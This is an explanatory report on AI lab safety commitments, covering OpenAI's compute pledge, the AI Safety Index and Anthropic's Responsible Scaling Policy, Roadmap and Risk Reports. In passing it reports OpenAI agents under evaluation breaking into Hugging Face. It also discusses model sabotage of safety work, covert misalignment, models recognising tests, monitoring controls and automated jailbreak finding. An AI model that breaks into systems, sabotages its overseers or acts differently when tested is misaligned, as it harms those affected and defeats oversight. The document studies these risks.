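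The reorganization itself is easier to defend. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the possible benefits of moving the researchers into OpenAI's main research division, but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building the models can test their ideas on those models and may find it easier to get computing power. But their managers may care more about the next release than about a problem several years away. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because there is no longer a separate team whose size and budget they can ask about.

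### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI closed another safety team in 2024 besides Superalignment. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had also disbanded the team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person. Campbell said the research organization had gradually become more focused on products.

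OpenAI has continued alignment research under other names. By mid-2026 Mia Glaese led its alignment work and Johannes Heidecke led a division called Safety Systems, according to the company's survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their groups study how models work internally, test for dangerous capabilities, and look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. One group works on automating alignment research, which was central to the Superalignment plan. OpenAI did not say how many people or how much computing power these groups had, so it is impossible to tell whether they have more of either than Superalignment did.

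The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, has also committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The resilience work includes safety research and independent testing, but the foundation didn't give a separate amount for either.

*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a separate 20% figure from August 2026, the approximate amount that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds to its computing costs. This is a substantial expense, but it covers monitoring models in use and has no direct connection to the 2023 pledge. As an illustration, if the extra cost applied to everything OpenAI runs, every 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take up a sixth of the total. Under Altman's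 broad 2024 definition, that would account for most of the 20% before OpenAI funded any alignment experiments.

### The proposal for one-third of research budgets

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for a larger commitment in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, urging major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

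Because the target is a share of a continuing budget, the amount would rise as a company spent more. It would count all spending, including salaries, and would apply to governments as well as companies. It would also count a much wider range of work than OpenAI's pledge. Research on controlling superintelligence would qualify, and work on privacy or discrimination might too. A company could therefore meet the target with very little work on the most severe risks.

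A sudden move to one-third could also be hard to staff, because experienced safety researchers are scarce. A company that had to spend the money quickly might relabel existing projects as safety work. Some of the increase could go to computing power, but someone would still have to design the experiments. Raising the target over several years would give the field time to train people, though capability spending would keep growing in the meantime.

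No leading AI developer appears to have adopted the one-third target. OpenAI's pledge, made three months before the target was proposed, is probably the closest any has come, and it was for a fixed amount of computing power.

### How much safety work there is

No one has a complete count of the people who work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one of the more careful attempts, listed organizations in the field and estimated the staff at each. The total was about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. The numbers for large companies are partly guesses, and the list leaves out many people who make existing products safer. The total is also more than a year old, and the field is growing fast.

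The companies could settle much of this, but most have chosen not to. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked companies how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it said that team's mission was immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Someone who counts only research on future systems might count none of that team. Headcounts can also change quickly, as when Anthropic moved staff to safety work in 2026.

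Research papers are easier to count because they are public. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. Bengio, Hinton and their coauthors gave a range of 1% to 3% in the revised version of their proposal, published in *Science* in 2024. The result depends heavily on which topics count as safety. A study of why an image classifier fails in fog concerns reliability, but it may have little to do with preventing an advanced model from deceiving its developers. Paper counts also leave out research that companies keep private, and they give a short workshop paper the same weight as a project that took a year.

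Spending is the hardest to estimate. Companies rarely report safety as a separate cost, and the same expense can improve both safety and the product, as when a company trains a model to follow instructions. Grants are more visible, but a funder may spend one year's pledge over many years. It can also be unclear whether a grant counts as safety spending. OpenAI told the institute about a $2 million program for research on AI and mental health, which counts only under a broad definition of safety.

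### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute avoids some of these problems by grading what companies do. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each company's final grade is the average of its six area scores on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The existential safety area, which covers plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, is the closest to the subject of the Superalignment pledge.

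| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The low grades for existential safety are more informative than small differences in the overall ranking. OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute had also added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, so part of any change could come from the new criteria.

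The reviewers set their own weights for the indicators and relied mainly on public information that the institute could not independently verify. A company that does good work in private may get a worse grade than it deserves. Some indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. Companies get credit under one for answering the institute's own survey, and under another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. None of the 37 indicators measures the share of a company's money or computing power that goes to safety, so the index can't be used to check a promise like OpenAI's.

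### Whether inputs are worth measuring

Meeting a target for resources doesn't guarantee results. A company could use a fifth of its computing power on badly chosen experiments and learn nothing, while a small team with a good idea might make progress. A fixed target could also encourage waste, because managers would get credit for using chips whether or not the work needed them.

One argument for such targets is that inputs are easier to check than outcomes, but this holds only if the company defines what it counts and lets someone outside see the records. Nobody can yet measure how close researchers are to aligning a superintelligence, but a company can record how many hours its chips spent on each project. OpenAI must have had such records, since it reviewed its allocations every quarter. But outsiders never saw them, and even the team didn't know how the company meant to calculate the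 20%.

The Superalignment case gives some support to the view that a team without resources produces little. The team published at least one significant result on a small budget but had to hold back its larger plans. Nobody knows what those plans would have achieved with the full 20%, and losing both leaders would have hurt the team in any case. A very low allocation of computing power is still useful evidence that work needing a lot of it is probably not getting done, though a high allocation is much weaker evidence of success.

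A more useful pledge would reserve a share of all computing power used in each quarter, list the kinds of work that count, and require an outside auditor to check the records. It should also include a rule for computing power that the safety teams don't use, such as carrying it over to the next quarter, so that managers can't claim to meet the target while turning down the teams' requests.

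## Testing at set intervals: Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2025

Unlike OpenAI's pledge two months earlier, which reserved resources for safety work, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) put conditions on how fast the company could build more capable models. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities on a schedule, and would stop training or releasing more capable ones if the matching safeguards weren't ready. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, helped write the policy.

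Like any if-then commitment, the policy depended on Anthropic noticing in time that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. Much of the first version therefore dealt with when to test and how early a test should give a warning.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

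| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to help an attacker much | Training to refuse harmful requests, security against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Security that most non-state attackers can't defeat, expert attempts at misuse that fail |
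| ASL-4 | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It left ASL-4 undefined because it thought rules written so far ahead would not last, but promised to define that level before training its first ASL-3 model.

Anthropic needed ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, because anyone who stole the model could retrain it to stop refusing requests. Protections against misuse by customers only had to be ready before the model was deployed.

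### When Anthropic had to test

Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold, including during training. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves with 10 units of computation what used to take 20, a model trained with those 10 units has an effective compute of 20. Anthropic would estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicted text it had not seen before.

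Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because a model can improve after its main training. Its developers may find better prompts, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples).

The tests were supposed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. To check whether a model could operate on its own, Anthropic planned to use tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as secretly adding a hidden behavior to another AI model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the warning came when it passed half the tasks. This is a low bar. A model with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still pass a task about 65% of the time:

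$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate without much trouble, so even a rare success should count as a warning.

### How the fourfold trigger and the sixfold buffer fit together

A model might cross a threshold between two scheduled tests, so Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x. If a model would reach the dangerous level at an effective compute of $C$, the tests should already give a warning at $C/6$.

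In the worst case, a model is just below $C/6$ when Anthropic tests it, so there is no warning. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, when the model is at

$$4 \times \frac{C}{6} = \frac{2}{3}C$$

The second test gives a warning while the model is still below the dangerous level. More generally, if the buffer is $b$ and the testing interval is $k$, effective compute can still grow by at least a factor of $b/k$ after the first warning before the model reaches that level. With Anthropic's numbers, that factor is 6/4, or 1.5.

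The next table shows how the remaining room depends on where the tests fall. The dangerous level is 600 units, so the warning level is 100.

| Effective compute at the last test without a warning | Effective compute at the next test | Growth left before the dangerous level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 396 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 200 | 3 times |
| 25 | 100 | 6 times |

Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger than the interval so that it could keep training a model while the tests ran. If a 90-day training run at constant speed would reach the dangerous level on its last day, the fourfold trigger would come on day 60 in the worst case, leaving 30 days to finish the tests and stop training.

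The calculation depends on the buffer really being 6x. If the tests gave a warning only at $C/3$, a model could be just below that point at one test and at $4C/3$ by the next, which is a third past the dangerous level.

After a warning, Anthropic could continue training if the security required for the next level was already in place. Otherwise it had to pause and check whether the tests had been too sensitive. If they had, it could write new ones. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was ready. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

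### What went wrong in the first year

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 in October 2024 and reviewed how well it had followed the first version. In its public change log, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it did not meet, or may not have met, the policy's literal requirements.

Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The delay itself was harmless, because the time horizon grows by about 1% in three days if it doubles every seven months, and Anthropic used the extra time to improve its elicitation.

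Elicitation was a bigger problem. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or keeping the best of several answers. Such gaps use up part of the buffer without anyone noticing. Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much.

In one subject area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer, and it could not confidently predict the buffer's size with the methods it had. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. This is the most serious of the four because the whole schedule depended on the buffer. Anthropic said that the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need real predictions later.

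The fourth depended on how the policy was read. Anthropic had replaced the example tasks for autonomy with ones it considered better, but under one reading it was required to change the policy first, which it had not done.

Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these conclusions at the time. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

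### From three months to six

Version 2.0 extended the calendar interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold trigger. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The missing elicitation techniques make this plausible, since rushed teams would be expected to skip such work. A test that underestimates a model can do more harm than a late test, because it gives false reassurance until the next round.

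A longer interval also lets models change more between tests. The next table applies the growth formula for time horizons to both intervals.

| Interval between tests | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 1.35 times | 1.78 times |
| Six months | 1.81 times | 3.17 times |

At the faster pace, models change about as much in three months as they used to in six. To keep growth between tests to the original 1.35 times, a developer would now have to test every six or seven weeks. Version 2.0 allowed about a month for each full assessment, so teams would have only about two or three weeks between finishing one and starting the next.

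Time horizon and effective compute measure different things, and the fourfold trigger would have brought tests forward if training had sped up. But it did not count improvements made after the main training, and those were the reason for having a calendar interval. In 2024 Anthropic informally estimated that they were worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. That is about 1.3 times in three months and 1.7 times in six. A model could therefore fall just short of both triggers after growing by a factor of

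$$4 \times 3^{1/4} \approx 5.3$$

with the three-month interval, or

$$4 \times 3^{1/2} \approx 6.9$$

with the six-month one. Only the first fits inside a 6x buffer.

By then Anthropic had replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests, because it judged the science of testing too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof. The first policy had relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance, but now the company had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

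### The schedules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published intervals of their own. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough, along with a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. Google DeepMind said in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, that it aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

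| Company | First schedule | Later rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Every 2x, or after a major breakthrough | Before each new or updated deployment that could reach a threshold (2025) |
| Anthropic | Every 4x, and every three months | Every 4x, or six months of later improvements (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Regularly, with no fixed interval (2025) |

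If a company's effective compute grew 64-fold, the compute triggers alone would lead to six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. The companies may calculate effective compute differently, so the real difference could be smaller or larger. Frequent tests are of limited use if the threshold is too high. An early commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general approach but raised this concern and urged OpenAI to lower its thresholds in the final version.

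OpenAI dropped the fixed interval in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing mainly to deployment. The requirement covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some systems that only its own staff use. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model, with warning levels set in advance. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI automated these tests because it was releasing better models more often than before.

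Under this rule, the number of tests rises with the number of releases. But a model can become dangerous before anyone plans to release it, and OpenAI has to test during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

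Risks during development became much harder to ignore in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were still under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to extend the framework to training. In September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this and described the most rigorous form of such documentation as an aspiration.

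Google DeepMind also dropped its numerical testing intervals in 2025. It now promises to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. This gives its staff room to respond to a sudden jump in capability, but outsiders could no longer detect a three-day delay in testing.

### Activating ASL-3 without proof

The burden of proof in version 2.0 led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier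 model, so it treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had anticipated this situation in a footnote to version 2.0, which allowed for a long period when the company could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. The rule suits tests that are close to saturation, because uncertain results then lead to more protection instead of less. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate questions from biologists, but that is less serious than leaving out safeguards that could stop someone from starting an epidemic.

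Anthropic could act quickly because it had begun early, publishing its plans for the ASL-3 protections seven months before. The plans included limits on who could use a model with reduced safeguards, filters that check questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring for anything the filters miss, and a process for fixing new jailbreaks. Anthropic expected the security standard to require about 5% to 10% of its employees. A company that waited for proof before starting this work would have had to delay its model or release it without the protections.

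Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covered. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been in practice, but a skilled employee with good access is one of the more realistic threats to a model. The timing also makes it look as though Anthropic changed the standard to fit the security it had.

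### Ruling out AI R&D-4

The next threshold to cause problems was the one for AI research and development. Version 2.0 had combined two abilities in it, and version 2.1 split them into separate thresholds in March 2025. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, to roughly two years' worth in one year.

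Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic chose AI research as a threshold because automating it could make capabilities advance faster than anyone could evaluate them.

It is much easier to show that a model can't do a junior researcher's job when it still fails at basic programming. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its models fell short of such a researcher mostly in skills that are harder to test, such as choosing a sensible next experiment or noticing after a week that a project was going nowhere. Measurements of task length did not settle the question either, because METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very uncertain.

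In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had already promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, not to rely on that judgment alone and to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Sabotage here means a model using its access to undermine the people it works for, for instance by hiding a flaw in safety software. Such a report is useful whether a model is just below the AI R&D-4 threshold or just above it, so Anthropic could do much of the work the threshold would have required without first deciding whether the model had crossed it.

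This was a sensible way to deal with a vague threshold, but a promise to write a report is weaker than a requirement to show that the risks are under control. The year before, doubt about the threshold had been enough for Anthropic to activate the full set of safeguards for Opus 4. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted to growing doubt but decided that the model was below the threshold and published a report.

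### Did the schedule keep safety in step?

The policy's clearest success was ASL-3. Anthropic defined the protections in 2023, worked on them while its models were still below the threshold, and had them ready for the first model that might need them. The schedule probably helped by making the company check regularly how close its models were to the threshold, although the requirement to prove that a model was safe enough mattered more than the exact interval. Other developers followed Anthropic's example. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

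The policy was less successful at preparing for the next level, ASL-4. Version 2.1 defined thresholds beyond ASL-3 two months before Opus 4 came out, which partly kept the original promise. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. In its first sketch of them in 2023, Anthropic had suggested that security at that level would likely take new research and several years of planning. More frequent tests could not have solved this, because a warning is of little use until the safeguards have been worked out.

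The policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic's own staff and executives made that decision. Williams and Freund report that the company acknowledged this problem when it later rewrote the policy. The incentive becomes more dangerous as tests approach saturation, because the decision then depends more on judgment. There is no evidence that it changed the decision on Opus 4.6, but outsiders would have had difficulty telling if it had.

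Even the promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, a footnote let the company consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

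Anthropic replaced version 2.2 two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report. Version 3 removed the implied promise to pause. It also merged the two AI research thresholds into one at the higher level, so the company no longer had to decide whether its models could do the work of a junior researcher.

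## Published goals and regular Risk Reports: Anthropic's policy since 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It drops most of the conditions that required the company to hold back a model. Anthropic now publishes safety goals with target dates, reports every few months on how dangerous it thinks its models are, and recommends safeguards for the whole industry.

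### Why Anthropic dropped most of its conditions

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers were careful but one careful developer can't achieve much alone. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

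The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's model, holding back Claude may prevent little harm. But a model that sabotages Anthropic's own research is an additional danger whatever other companies do, and a pause at Anthropic would reduce it.

Anthropic also no longer believed that it could specify the right tests and safeguards years ahead, so the new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a danger is under control, instead of the list of required protections that the old one would have set. This avoids tying a company to a test that its models have saturated, but Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer to have outside bodies judge this for the whole industry.

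The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
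| Models replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about specific threats | Show the same for well-funded teams, including ones that might steal the model |
| Models sabotage work that people rely on them for | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Show that models won't make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
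| Models automate research, especially AI research | Improve security, monitoring, alignment assessments and red-teaming (simulated attacks), and publish the results | Show that attackers, employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for the other two recommendations. The one for automated research is especially demanding because it would probably require security against capable state attackers and controls that even the company's chief executive couldn't get around.

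### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains Anthropic's dated goals. They are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. It hopes that public deadlines will get teams to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on the work on ASL-3 protections.

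However, Anthropic would have had to delay a model if the ASL-3 protections had been late, whereas it only has to explain itself if it misses a Roadmap goal. Embarrassment may be enough to make a company finish an internal report on time, but a delayed model release is a much larger penalty.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped. The record below combines it with the current Roadmap and runs through the October 19, 2026 update.

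| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Reported complete on April 2, with two projects |
| Study how customer data retention affects safety | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29; Anthropic later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Assess what extreme security for research would require | May 15, 2026, then September 30 | Postponed, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
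| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Completed |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Reported complete on July 8 |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Outperform outside testers at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
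| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open; expanded to include data centers and computing platforms |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open; added in October |
| Propose ways for policymakers to target the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Open; added in October |

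Most of these goals are activities, such as writing a report or building a prototype, so Anthropic can meet them without showing that anyone is safer. Outsiders can still learn more from these goals than they could from OpenAI's computing pledge, because they can compare Anthropic's published promises with what it later reported.

Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for postponing the security goal. It moved people to its broader list of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. In May it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so it seems to have changed its view. But the delay lasted four and a half months, and at the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models would grow about 2.4 times in that period.

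The Constitution goal had a worse outcome. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of changing the document internally. In July, it reworded the promise so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the change. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it allows a longer delay.

Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. A check of its training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running the check routinely. That was reasonable, but Anthropic then retired the whole goal without replacing it, which left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas.

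Anthropic had high confidence that it would complete most of the alignment assessment work for this goal, but only moderate confidence in the part that used interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It delivered the interpretability work but fell short on the red-teaming, although it had warned that more red-teaming was needed.

The deadlines for the open goals may also be too late. Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on the models it expected to build. The goal for monitoring internal AI development was still open and not due for more than seven weeks,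 and the list of security improvements wasn't due until the following July.

### How Anthropic judged the red-teaming goal

Anthropic runs a bug bounty program that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the program's participants combined. The goal covered classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was moderately confident that it could do this by January 1, 2027.

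It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that had run between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used eight questions from the bounties and three generations of filters, which makes

$$8 \times 3 = 24$$

pairs of a question and a filter. For each pair, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

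Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because the same eight questions appear three times. But suppose the system and the best human were equally likely to come out ahead on each question. The chance of the system leading on all eight would still be only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{256}$$

or about 0.4%.

The comparison may not match the goal. Anthropic had promised to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty participants, and it concluded that they were. The best submission from a large group sets a high bar for finding one serious jailbreak, but it is a weaker test of finding many different ones. If a hundred people find 30 different weaknesses, a system that finds one better jailbreak hasn't matched the range of their findings. The comparison also covered only biological weapons, although the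 goal had included chemical ones, and Anthropic graded the result itself.

Even with those reservations, this is probably the Roadmap's best result. A developer that can test a new filter in two days can do so before release and again after each fix. If a bounty takes two months, the system allows about 30 rounds of testing in that time, a speedup that few other kinds of safety work have matched.

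But the result is about finding weaknesses, and someone still has to fix them. It also doesn't show that the filters would stop a state-sponsored team, the kind of attacker Anthropic hoped to stay ahead of, because a government can spend far more time and money than bounty participants do.

### The Risk Report cycle

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models that were public on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models whose risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Such models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

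For each danger, Anthropic has to describe the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. It also has to report any missed Roadmap goals and any changes to its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary lapses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision.

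With the longest permitted interval and the oldest permitted coverage date, the information in a report could be about seven months old when the next one appears. At METR's November pace, the time horizon would grow in that time by a factor of

$$2^{7/3.6} \approx 3.8$$

Anthropic also publishes updates between reports to keep up with faster changes. It must analyze a new public model at release if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For an internal model, it has 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. This deadline doesn't limit how long the company can use a model before making that determination.

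Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions are that extensive. The trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can request a review in other cases.

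A mandatory reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and gets the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. It sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board, usually too late to influence the decision. Anthropic has said it may require earlier reviews.

So far, Anthropic has sought reviews before its rules clearly required them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows the value and the weakness of this arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it did neither. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning more easily than its facts. Their review appeared on October 20, more than two months after the report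 it assessed.

Anthropic amended the policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and required its approval of reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for updates between reports |
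| 3.4 | July 8 | Introduced the 30-day coverage rule, revised the AI research threshold, and limited guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees |

Giving the trust a say over reviewers made the process more independent, but version 3.4 reduced the number of employees entitled to see a complete report. Anthropic still shares a minimally redacted version more widely. Version 3.4 also required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted something.

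The new weapons threshold is easier to reach in that it covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, while the old one required far more harm. But it is harder to reach in that a model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, when before it only had to significantly help expert-backed teams. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2.

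### What the August 2026 report disclosed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The report's coverage date was July 15, so Anthropic used the full 30 days that version 3.4 of its policy allows.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length for a conclusion that the old policy might have based on a few tests. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice. Other claims address whether monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if the earlier claims were wrong. This is better than relying on one test, but some of the claims depend on the same evidence. For instance, several become weaker if models recognize when someone is testing them, which Anthropic lists among the limitations.

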